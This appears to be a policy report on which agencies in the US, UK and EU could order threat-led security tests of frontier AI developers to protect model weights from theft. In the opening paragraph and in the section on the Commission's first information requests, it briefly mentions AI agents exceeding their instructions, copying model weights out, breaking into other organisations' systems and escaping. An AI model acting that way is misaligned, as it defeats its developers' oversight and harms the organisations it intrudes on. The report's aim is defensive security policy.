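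The NSA and CISA helped write CAISI's incident guide, which came out on 16 October and contains ten voluntary practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include watching channels through which an AI agent could copy model weights, testing the controls on agents, bringing in independent auditors, and sharing incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA's centre, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The practices deal with agents that exceed their instructions, a danger that starts inside the developer's systems. A foreign thief who took over an employee's account would need some of the same routes out of those systems, so blocking them would help protect the developer against both.

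### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and how they could respond better, including with powers they already have. That review could identify gaps in the testing of developers. But Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting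 the Force as a conventional regulator, and Trump's announcement gave it no power to order companies to do anything.

Clayton, who now oversees the intelligence agencies, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. That experience might help him design a testing authority, but his stated views make a new statute less likely. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he considers existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws able to deal with harm from AI. Those laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, so they could help a hospital sue after an attack with a stolen model but would not make a developer find the weakness first.

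### An agency that exploits flaws

An NSA team testing a developer might discover an unknown flaw in the software that divides a data centre's machines among customers. The developer would want its supplier to fix the flaw immediately. The NSA might want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it, because a Chinese laboratory could be using the same software. General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, so he is responsible for both defending American systems and attacking foreign ones.

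The NSA has made this choice badly at least once. For years it kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting it. It warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had taken the tool. Hackers published EternalBlue in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, disrupting about a third of English hospital trusts.

Both governments have procedures for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. In the US, a board drawn from several departments weighs the interests for and against disclosure under a charter published in 2017, with the NSA as its secretariat. GCHQ's procedure, published in 2018, starts from the position that disclosure is best, and a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC oversees it. The US government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not report how many it had kept secret,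 so outsiders cannot tell whether its procedure favours defence.

The NSA's defenders can cite its recent work on encryption. After AI companies discovered new cryptographic weaknesses, the agency publicly urged users of national security systems to upgrade, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It also joined CISA and the National Cyber Director's office in stating that the advances posed no immediate, widespread threat. This is useful defensive work, but the companies had found and disclosed those weaknesses, so it doesn't show how the NSA would handle the harder case of a flaw that only it knows about.

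The conflict would probably affect few findings. If testers get in through a shared password or a badly configured server, the weakness is of little use against anyone else, and the American charter does not count poor configuration as a flaw to consider. But the rare flaw in widely used software matters most, and a developer could not know whether its testers had left one out of the report. A statute should therefore exempt flaws found during a test from these procedures and require the testers to report all of them to the developer and the software's maker.

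### Surveillance and foreign customers

AI developers hold many private conversations between people and chatbots. An NSA team with administrator access could read some of them, and the agency already collects foreigners' communications from American companies under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A German manufacturer whose staff use an American chatbot might reasonably wonder whether a security test would give the NSA another way to collect their conversations.

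American companies have lost business over this fear before. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, the German government said it would end a contract with the telephone company Verizon. The civil-liberties group EPIC is also suspicious of the present administration. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to privacy and constitutional rights.

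Private testers could reduce the problem. The NSA could brief a cleared private team on the attacker's methods without entering the developer's network. The scope could exclude customers' conversations, and the developer could keep its own record of what the testers opened. Foreign customers might remain suspicious, but they would also be harmed if a hostile state stole the developer's data, and some already buy from companies that do classified work for the US government. A civilian authority could explain these safeguards more convincingly than the NSA.

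CISA has an advantage here because it does not collect foreign intelligence. But it shares information with agencies that do, so the statute would have to restrict what it passed on.

Developers may also fear that the government will use test findings in a contract dispute. NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although waivers are possible. Breaking Defense reads the memorandum as unwelcoming to Anthropic but notes that the NSA is using the company's Claude Mythos model. If the NSA tested Anthropic and found a serious weakness, officials who already wanted to end its contracts would have a new reason to do so, while those who depended on Mythos might prefer a milder report.

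In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, calls the United States one of the largest customers of a technology it did not design and "cannot replicate". This dependence gives the NSA a more direct interest in developers' security than a regulator with no AI of its own would have. But the NSA's interest is in the systems it relies on, and the security of a developer's unreleased model might matter more to everyone else.

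### Findings that nobody else can check

The public would have no way to check an NSA finding that a developer was secure. If the NSA told the developer that a state could steal its weights by a method too secret to describe, the developer would have to spend money on a problem it could not examine. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was already working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

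CBEST reports are secret too, so secrecy alone does not disqualify an overseer. But in a CBEST test, the firm has its own copy of the report, private testers know what they did, and supervisors can question both. In an NSA test, one agency could supply the intelligence, carry out the attack and write the findings. Congress's intelligence committees and the agency's inspector general could examine the work, but usually only afterward and only if they chose to.

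The NSA and CISA have published useful findings without revealing a victim or a source. In October 2023 they released a list of ten common configuration mistakes in large organisations, drawn from many of their teams' assessments, including poor monitoring of internal networks, missing updates and administrator accounts with too much access. A similar list for AI developers could help companies that nobody had tested yet, though it couldn't show whether the tests were any good.

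### Why the NCSC avoids regulating

Companies call the NCSC when somebody has broken into their systems, and they are more willing to do so because it cannot fine them. In 2023 the NCSC agreed with the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, that it would not pass on what a company tells it about an incident without the company's consent. If the NCSC began ordering tests and punishing developers, they might become less open with it, as they might with the AI institutes. Companies in other industries might also become wary, even if the new powers covered only AI.

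The UK already separates technical support from enforcement. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, GCHQ receives incident reports and gives technical help, while sector regulators enforce the rules. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also approves private companies to test government systems under a scheme called CHECK, but this does not make it the regulator of the organisations tested.

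Most companies that contact the NCSC do so by choice, whereas banks keep talking to their supervisors because they have to. It seems unwise to risk thousands of these voluntary relationships over a few AI developers when another British body could hold the powers to compel. CISA also depends on voluntary cooperation, though Congress has already given it a few powers to compel.

### How the agencies score on the eight powers

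These agencies are strongest on intelligence and secrecy, unlike the AI institutes. Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 protects information about the NSA's activities from disclosure, and the UK's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ.

| Power | NSA | CISA | NCSC | What a statute must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designate developers | No; decides only which models are "covered" | No | No | A public threshold for companies |
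| 2. Order a test and set its date | No | No; can enter only federal civilian systems unasked | No | A duty to undergo the test |
| 3. Approve scope, scenarios and testers | Partly; certifies military red teams | Partly; agrees terms for its own tests | Partly; approves private testers for government work | A right to block a test until the plan is sound |
| 4. Make the intrusion lawful | Partly; needs the company's consent | Partly; same | Partly; same | Protection for testers, including on a host's machines |
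| 5. Receive and pass on intelligence | Yes, to people with clearance | Partly; depends on other agencies | Yes, to people with clearance | A regular route to private testers |
| 6. Obtain full results and keep them secret | Partly; has results of its own tests | Partly; same | Partly; same | A right to others' reports, and limits on their use |
| 7. Require repairs and penalise refusal | No | No; can direct only federal civilian agencies | No | Deadlines, fines and appeals, preferably under another body |
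| 8. Share or recognise tests across borders | Partly; shares intelligence with allies | Partly; works with foreign cyber agencies | Partly; shares intelligence with allies | Rules for accepting foreign tests |

These agencies could supply a testing authority with intelligence and, if they had enough staff, some of its testers. They are much less suited to choosing which developers to test and enforcing repairs. CISA could take on more of that work than the NSA or the NCSC, but it would need more staff and would lose some of the trust its advice depends on.

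The statute must limit how an intelligence agency uses the access and findings, whatever role the agency plays. The central clause might read: "No person may use access or information obtained through a test except to carry out the test, repair the weaknesses or enforce this Act." This would bar the NSA from reading customers' conversations, keeping a flaw for use abroad or giving the Pentagon information to use in a contract dispute. An exception for an immediate threat to life would be reasonable, but a general one for "national security" would let the agency do most of what the clause forbids.

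The agency should also have to delete any customer data that its testers copied by accident. Security-cleared inspectors from outside the agency would need to check this, because a developer cannot see what the NSA does with a password after the test.

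## The European AI Office and national cyber authorities in the EU

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has binding powers over frontier developers. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including a duty to protect those models from theft. However, EU lawmakers designed its powers for examining models, whereas a threat-led test attacks the network around a model. National cyber authorities can inspect networks under the NIS2 Directive, but it doesn't list AI developers among the organisations it covers.

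### The duty to protect a model

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier developers. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a tenth of the top threshold in RAND's SAFE-AI plan. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The Commission can also designate models below it.

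These developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and could respond by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

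The recital calls for this protection "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that it should start before release. A model that a developer uses only internally could well be the one a thief wants most, but the developer might argue that the Act doesn't cover it because it isn't on the EU market.

### What the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026

Developers have had the security duty since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then get a transition period (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate models under Article 92. It can also require corrective measures under Article 93 (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026) and, in an extreme case, make a developer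 withdraw its model from the market.

Article 93 is awkward to use for security. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission order compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but not with Article 55. To order better protection of a model's weights, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious, well-supported concern about systemic risk. It could instead fine the developer for breaching Article 55.

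The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could therefore pay up to $600 million. The Act as now in force applies the same ceiling to refusing information, access or a corrective measure, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for refusing information or access. American companies have reason to take the threat of fines seriously, since the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

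Taking a model off the European market would not fix weak security. The developer would lose customers, but the weights would stay on the same servers and be just as easy to steal. The threat of withdrawal is therefore mainly useful for getting the developer to agree to other measures.

### Could Article 92 support an attack on a live network?

If the AI Office doubted a developer's account of its security and wanted testers to try to steal the model's weights, it might use *Article 92* of the AI Act. This article lets the Office evaluate a model for the provider's compliance with the Act if the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then appoint independent experts and request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools".

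The argument for a broad reading is based on the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must protect the model's physical infrastructure, and an evaluation limited to the model itself could not test whether it does.

The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) support this argument. Access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off logging of the Commission's access. An expert using a researcher's account without being logged seems similar to the malicious insider in a threat-led test. This breadth was deliberate. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March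 that the draft covered weights and hosting infrastructure, and the final version kept both.

However, there are good reasons to doubt the broad reading. Article 92 refers to evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the provider gives access after receiving a decision that specifies the means, conditions and deadline, whereas a threat-led tester tries to get access that nobody has granted. The decision could go to a small control group, but Article 92 does not require that group to keep it from the defenders.

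The logging rule is also less helpful than it looks. Its stated purpose is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, presumably so that a developer can't study the Commission's questions and prepare its model for them. In a threat-led test, the testers want to measure how defenders react, and switching off the logs would stop those defenders from seeing the attack.

Another part of the Act provides stronger evidence that Article 92 does not let the Office break into a developer's network. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The new provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, lets the Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. It also specifies when officials must inform national authorities and when they must apply to a court. But these powers concern certain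 AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and lawmakers did not give Article 92 similar provisions. Having set out the power to enter premises in such detail, they seem unlikely to have left a power to break into networks to be inferred from the word "evaluation".

The amendment was about systems, so it is weak evidence about models, but the broad reading still faces two legal problems. First, an implementing regulation can only arrange how the Commission uses powers the Act already gives it. Second, EU rules on computer crime require member states to punish intentional access to a system "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. The AI Act does not give testers a right of access, so they would still need consent from the developer and probably from its cloud host.

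Article 92 probably supports a cooperative test from the inside. Within limits set by the Commission's decision, an expert could be given an employee's account and check whether it gives access to the model's weights and whether the barriers against copying them work. This test would be worth doing, and the Commission could fine a developer that refused access. The article does not seem to cover a covert attack on an unwilling developer.

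Article 93 offers a more promising route. A developer in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that wanted to avoid a long investigation could promise a threat-led test every two years, with a scope that the Office approves. The developer's consent would cover the intrusion into its systems, and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer broke its promise. But such commitments would bind only the developers that offered them.

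### What the Code of Practice asks for

Most large developers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk and says that signatories should use "at least the state of the art" in many cases. Each signatory must define a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, malicious insiders and any others the company expects. The appropriate security measures depend on that goal (ALLAI, 2025).

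This gives the developer much control over how demanding its obligations are. A company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled employees may pass a review even though a foreign intelligence service would defeat its security. The Office can dispute the goal as inadequate under Article 55, but it would need evidence about the attackers the company actually faces.

The Code also asks signatories to check that their defences work. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these checks include regular independent external security reviews, frequent red teaming of network and physical access, and competitive programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. They are the closest any European rule for AI developers comes to threat-led testing. But the developer chooses the reviewers and scope, and the Code does not require tests to be kept secret from the defenders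 or to use scenarios based on current intelligence.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. TechInformed reported after the Code's launch that xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here, that Meta had refused the whole Code, and that no Chinese company had signed. A company that refuses the Code is still bound by Article 55 and has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. According to Christoph, it can also expect more requests for information than a signatory.

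The European Commission focuses its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code. Signatories must report to the Office on each model and its security measures, and the Office can use Article 91 to demand the underlying reviews. If a review showed that testers had gained access to the model's weights, the Office could ask what the developer had repaired, open an evaluation or start proceedings for a fine. It could not treat a signature as proof of good security, because the recitals to the Digital Omnibus confirm that codes do not create a presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026).

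### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two separate sets of requests. One required the 30-odd companies to explain their copyright policies and missing summaries of training data. The other, sent to recipients the Commission did not name, covered safety and security. If this account is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer questions about security.

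The security requests covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. They followed incidents in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the Commission's immediate concern was probably models escaping rather than theft by intruders, though some of the same barriers help against both.

On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had named OpenAI and Anthropic, along with several Chinese companies, as recipients of requests for information. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The Office could learn from them whether anyone has tried to steal each developer's weights in a test,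 and how far they got.

If the replies are too vague, the Office can move to an evaluation. It is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission also promises an EU evaluation capacity, expected to start work in 2027. Both are for testing what models can do, so neither would give the Office staff who know how to manage a covert attack on a company.

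### Staff and conflicts of interest

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Threat-led tests require few managers, and the Office could probably find posts for them. Finding people who have run such tests would be harder, but the Office might borrow them from the European Central Bank or a national central bank.

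The Commission also has a conflict of interest. Its July action plan calls for more investment in Europe's own "sovereign" advanced AI. An American developer could object that the institution promoting its European rivals would also hold details of its security weaknesses. The rules on evaluations partly address this concern. Outside experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contract they have had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Developers can also object to particular experts. But these rules apply to the experts, not to the Commission's own industrial policy.

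### Weights held in the United States

The AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Office can therefore demand that a developer in San Francisco give it access to a model whose weights are in Texas. The rules on access to hosting infrastructure contain no territorial limit.

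That access would be hard to use in the United States. European officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas on their own authority, and even the new inspection powers over AI systems cover only premises "located in the Union". An EU order, like a British one, would not protect testers under American law. The US government might also object to a foreign authority obtaining the weights of a model that Washington regards as important to national security, or a written account of how to steal them.

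The developer could leave the European market or delay a release there. Either would be costly for a company with many European customers, so the Commission has real bargaining power over most frontier developers. It has much less over a developer that sells little in Europe. It also has little claim to test systems that a developer runs only for the Pentagon, because the AI Act excludes military uses.

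### What national authorities can do under NIS2

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets security rules for organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. National authorities enforce it, and in Germany the main one is the Federal Office for Information Security.

Their powers over "essential" entities, broadly the large organisations in the most critical sectors, look a lot like a supervisor's:

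- **Inspections.** Officials can visit premises, carry out random checks and demand documents.
- **Audits.** The authority can order regular or targeted audits by an independent body, and the organisation normally pays for a targeted one.
- **Security scans.** The authority can look for vulnerable systems, with the organisation's cooperation where necessary.
- **Enforcement.** The authority can issue binding instructions and set a deadline for carrying out an audit's recommendations. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

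For less critical "important" entities, the authorities generally act only after receiving evidence of a problem, and the maximum fines are lower.

A security scan looks for weaknesses without exploiting them, so it is much more limited than a threat-led test. An authority might reasonably order an audit that included a penetration test, but the power to order audits probably would not extend to a covert operation against the organisation's security staff.

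The larger problem is that the directive's list of activities does not include training AI models. The directive covers Google, Microsoft and Amazon because they provide cloud computing. It might also cover OpenAI or Anthropic, because it counts software that customers use remotely as cloud computing, and selling access to a model over the internet arguably fits. A developer might also count as a research organisation if its main goal is applied research for commercial use, though a company with tens of billions in sales could reasonably dispute that description.

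If a developer counted as a cloud provider, its security duties would cover the systems it uses for its operations as well as those that serve customers. These could include the machines that hold unreleased models. But the company subject to the duties might be an Irish subsidiary, while its American parent might own those machines and make every decision about them.

A cloud company with several European offices is supervised by the EU country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes those decisions outside the EU, it is supervised by the EU country where it runs its security operations or has the most staff. For many American technology companies, this is likely to be Ireland. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned Ireland and 18 other countries that they had not fully written NIS2 into national law. Even once Ireland has done so, it seems unwise to make the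 testing of the world's leading AI developers depend on one small country's interpretation of "cloud".

### ENISA

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments, writes guidance and helps national authorities work together, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Agence Europe reports that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Under the July action plan, ENISA will help define how European organisations get access to advanced models for defensive work, and will work with the Commission's research centre to build a secure platform for testing such tools.

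The Cyber Solidarity Act is a more relevant precedent. Under it, the EU supports voluntary preparedness tests, including penetration tests, of organisations in highly critical sectors, and ENISA helps to develop the common scenarios and methods. ENISA could do the same for tests of AI developers and leave the decisions to the AI Office. It would need better intelligence than EU institutions usually have. Member states run the intelligence services and choose what to share with the EU.

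### The European bodies and the eight powers

The AI Office has more of the eight powers than the AI institutes or the intelligence-linked agencies, but it lacks the two that distinguish a threat-led test from a review of documents and models. The powers in the NIS2 column apply only to organisations that the directive covers, and a particular developer may not be one of them.

| Power | AI Office | NIS2 authorities | What a statute must add |
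|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designate developers | Yes, through their models | Partly; only in listed sectors | For NIS2, AI developers as a category |
| 2. Order a test and set its date | No; can order access for an evaluation | Partly; can order audits and scans | A duty to undergo a threat-led test |
| 3. Approve scope, scenarios and testers | Partly; for its own evaluations | Partly; for audits it orders | A right to block a test until it approves the plan |
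| 4. Make the intrusion lawful | No | No | Protection for testers, including on a host's machines |
| 5. Receive and pass on intelligence | No regular route | Partly; varies by country | A route from member states to cleared testers |
| 6. Obtain full results and keep them secret | Yes, if relevant to compliance | Yes, for covered organisations | Special handling for routes to the weights |
| 7. Require repairs and penalise refusal | Partly; heavy fines, but a slow route to repairs | Yes, for covered organisations | Repair deadlines tied to the test |
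| 8. Share or recognise tests across borders | Partly; one regulator for the whole EU | Partly; mutual assistance within the EU | Agreements with the US and UK |

### Guidance, a delegated act or a new law

The quickest change would be for the Commission to issue guidance that it will normally regard a developer's security as "adequate" only if independent testers have attacked it under realistic conditions. Signatories could add the same expectation to the Code, and they can already discuss it in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Developers that had not been tested would then have to explain why, but the Office still could not choose the date of a test or send in testers.

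The Commission could not use a delegated act to add compulsory threat-led testing to Article 55 of the AI Act. Delegated acts amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law, and the Commission may adopt them only where that law allows it. The AI Act allows them for matters such as the computing threshold and the documentation that developers must keep, but not for adding this requirement.

A DORA-style test therefore needs new legislation. The simplest version would be an extra article in the AI Act requiring providers of models with systemic risk to undergo a threat-led test at intervals the Office sets. Detailed rules like those for banks would then set out the procedure. Lawmakers could instead use the negotiations on a revised Cybersecurity Act. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, acknowledged that those talks could be used to identify gaps "including those related to AI",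 according to Agence Europe.

The EU can be slow to legislate. The Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, and it did not apply until January 2025. But the Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, between November 2025 and July 2026, partly because AI Act deadlines were approaching. Before any new law applies, the AI Office could seek a binding commitment from a single developer and run the first test under it.

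## Sector regulators

The European AI Office can fine a frontier developer, but its staff have no experience of managing simulated attacks. Some regulators of older industries do, though only with companies in their own sectors. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, oversees simulated attacks on telecoms companies, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock armed assaults on nuclear power plants. A government could extend the remit of a regulator like these to AI developers instead of creating a new authority, and a few laws passed for other industries already partly cover those developers.

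### Ofcom's power to order tests

Ofcom's scheme, TBEST, borrows its method from CBEST. Testers simulate a well-resourced attack by a state or a large criminal group, according to Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work*. Telecoms companies take part voluntarily.

They also know that Ofcom could order a test. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* added a set of security duties and powers to the Communications Act 2003. Before that, as Technology's Legal Edge (2026) explains, operators decided for themselves which measures were "appropriate and proportionate". (British law leaves AI developers in roughly that position today.)

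Section 105A now requires telecoms providers to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, and section 105B lets ministers specify measures. Under section 105N, Ofcom can assess whether a provider complies, or pay somebody else to do so. The provider must cooperate and cover Ofcom's reasonable costs.

Section 105O (*Power of OFCOM to give assessment notices*) in effect authorises compulsory penetration tests, though it does not use the term. Ofcom can give a provider a notice requiring it to carry out specified tests or to arrange for someone else to do so. The notice can also require the provider to make staff available for interview. Ofcom may order a test that risks causing damage or a security compromise only if the testers use techniques that a real attacker might use.

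A summary from FCS, a trade association for communications companies, adds that Ofcom can make a notice urgent under sections 105P and 105Q and can have authorised people enter premises. If Ofcom finds a likely breach, it can propose interim steps. After hearing the provider's objections, it can order those steps under section 105V, part of *Enforcement of security duties*. The maximum fine for breaking the security duties is 10 per cent of turnover.

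Ofcom chose to keep TBEST voluntary alongside these powers, which is sensible because a willing company is more helpful during a test. But if a company refuses, Ofcom is in a stronger legal position than the Bank of England, because Ofcom's statute explicitly mentions tests.

The trade body techUK told Ofcom that some of its members were worried about TBEST's origins in CBEST, which was designed for financial services. They wanted to know how lessons from banks would apply to a phone network. AI developers would make the same complaint, with some reason, since neither a bank nor a phone company has an asset quite like model weights. This is a good reason to write new scenarios, but the roles of the control group, the testers and the regulator need much less change.

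Ofcom seems to be moving from waiting for reports towards closer supervision. It has told the government that it will make more use of inspections and "targeted testing" to check compliance. Its 2026 *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* renames the chapter on "compliance monitoring" as "supervisory compliance monitoring" and keeps a separate chapter on testing. The consultation on the draft closed in August.

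The telecoms security duties, and Ofcom's power under section 105O to order tests, apply only to providers of public communications networks and services. They do not cover AI developers, which send their chatbots' answers over other companies' networks. Parliament could extend section 105O to frontier developers with a fairly short amendment. Ofcom would then be the only candidate in Britain with both a statutory power to order tests and experience of overseeing them.

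The main objection to using Ofcom is that it already regulates broadcasting, post and online safety, and its security staff know phone networks rather than machine-learning clusters. It has also been trying to enforce British online safety rules against American websites, which many American politicians resent. They might not welcome Ofcom testing the security of American AI companies either.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

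The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested nuclear plants with "force-on-force" exercises since 1991, and Congress made them mandatory in 2005. Section 2210d of title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the NRC to evaluate security at the facilities it selects at least once every three years, and to include these exercises. The NRC must ensure that the plant corrects any serious defects. It may suspend an evaluation when the threat is heightened, and it must report the results to Congress every year in classified and unclassified versions.

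An exercise has two phases, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In the first, inspectors walk around the site, study where the guards would stand, and play through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios that target the weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. In the second, a team of mock attackers tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The plant keeps one guard force on real duty while another fights the attackers with simulated weapons.

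The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that nuclear plants get advance notice of mock attacks for safety reasons and so that they can organise the two guard forces. This is understandable when armed people are on the site, but because the guards know an attack is coming, the exercise measures how well they fight and gives little evidence of whether they would notice an intruder. A threat-led test of a network can be more secret because it doesn't put anyone at risk of being shot.

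The attackers must match the NRC's "design basis threat", which describes the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the enemy that a plant has to be able to defeat. Most of the detail is secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the NRC revised the description in 2007 to include attackers who operate in several teams and enter from several points. Congress had also told the NRC to consider cyber threats and help from plant employees.

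An AI testing authority should probably copy this idea and describe the same attacker for all developers, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer choose its own.

However, the NRC does not require nuclear plants to withstand attacks by foreign governments that are enemies of the United States, and leaves that defense to the armed forces. For a frontier AI developer, the most important attacker is a foreign intelligence service, and nobody else is guarding the developer's network. The hardest question for the authority would be how much of a state's effort a private company should be able to resist, and a strict requirement could add a great deal to the company's costs.

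### What the exercises found

Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, writes that the NRC had tested 57 plants with mock attacks by 1998 and that 27 had failed to stop a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for decades. By his account, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC ended it in the summer of 1998 but restored it after staff leaked their objections to the press.

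Plants do much better now. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises and judged the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The improvement is probably real, because the mock attackers have become more capable since the 1990s, though advance notice of the exercises may make the guards look better than they are. The NRC's grading certainly makes them look better. All eight ineffective exercises it recorded between 2018 and 2025 led only to a "Green" finding, which means very low security significance, so a reader of the public summary could easily miss that the mock attackers had beaten the guards.

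The NRC has ample power to enforce repairs, since it can fine a plant, change its licence or shut it down. Even so, the 1998 episode suggests that an AI testing authority might be most vulnerable after its first few tests, if the testers reached the model weights at several companies and those companies all complained at once. A statutory duty to test, like the one Congress passed in 2005, would make it harder for officials to quietly stop testing.

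### One company on both sides

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. If its attackers won, they would embarrass their colleagues and their employer's customers. The watchdog group POGO wrote to the NRC's chairman that this was "a blatant conflict of interest".

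The NRC replied that it had required enough separation within Wackenhut to keep the attackers independent. For instance, the lobbying group promised that the attack team's manager would report directly to the chief executive.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) reviewed the arrangement two years later. It found that Wackenhut and the lobbying group had taken reasonable steps, and that NRC inspectors could probably detect a rigged exercise. But nobody could guarantee that the two halves of the company never exchanged details of a scenario. The safeguards were also voluntary, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them.

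In June 2003 the Department of Energy had offered to supply the attackers instead, probably through a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants. NRC staff left the offer out of the options paper they gave the commissioners. They also advised against an in-house team, which would have needed 40 full-time recruits. The commissioners let the industry provide the attackers.

The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that a lapse in protecting the scenario for one exercise may have helped the guards perform better. The 2005 law requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results, and the NRC says it now insists on a clear separation between attackers and guards.

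AI developers could easily run into the same problem. Few private companies can convincingly imitate a foreign intelligence service, and many of them also sell monitoring software or emergency help after a break-in. The testing statute should forbid a company that monitors a developer's network from also testing it, because relying on a promise from the testers would put the authority in the same position as the NRC in 2006.

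### How the NRC is stepping back

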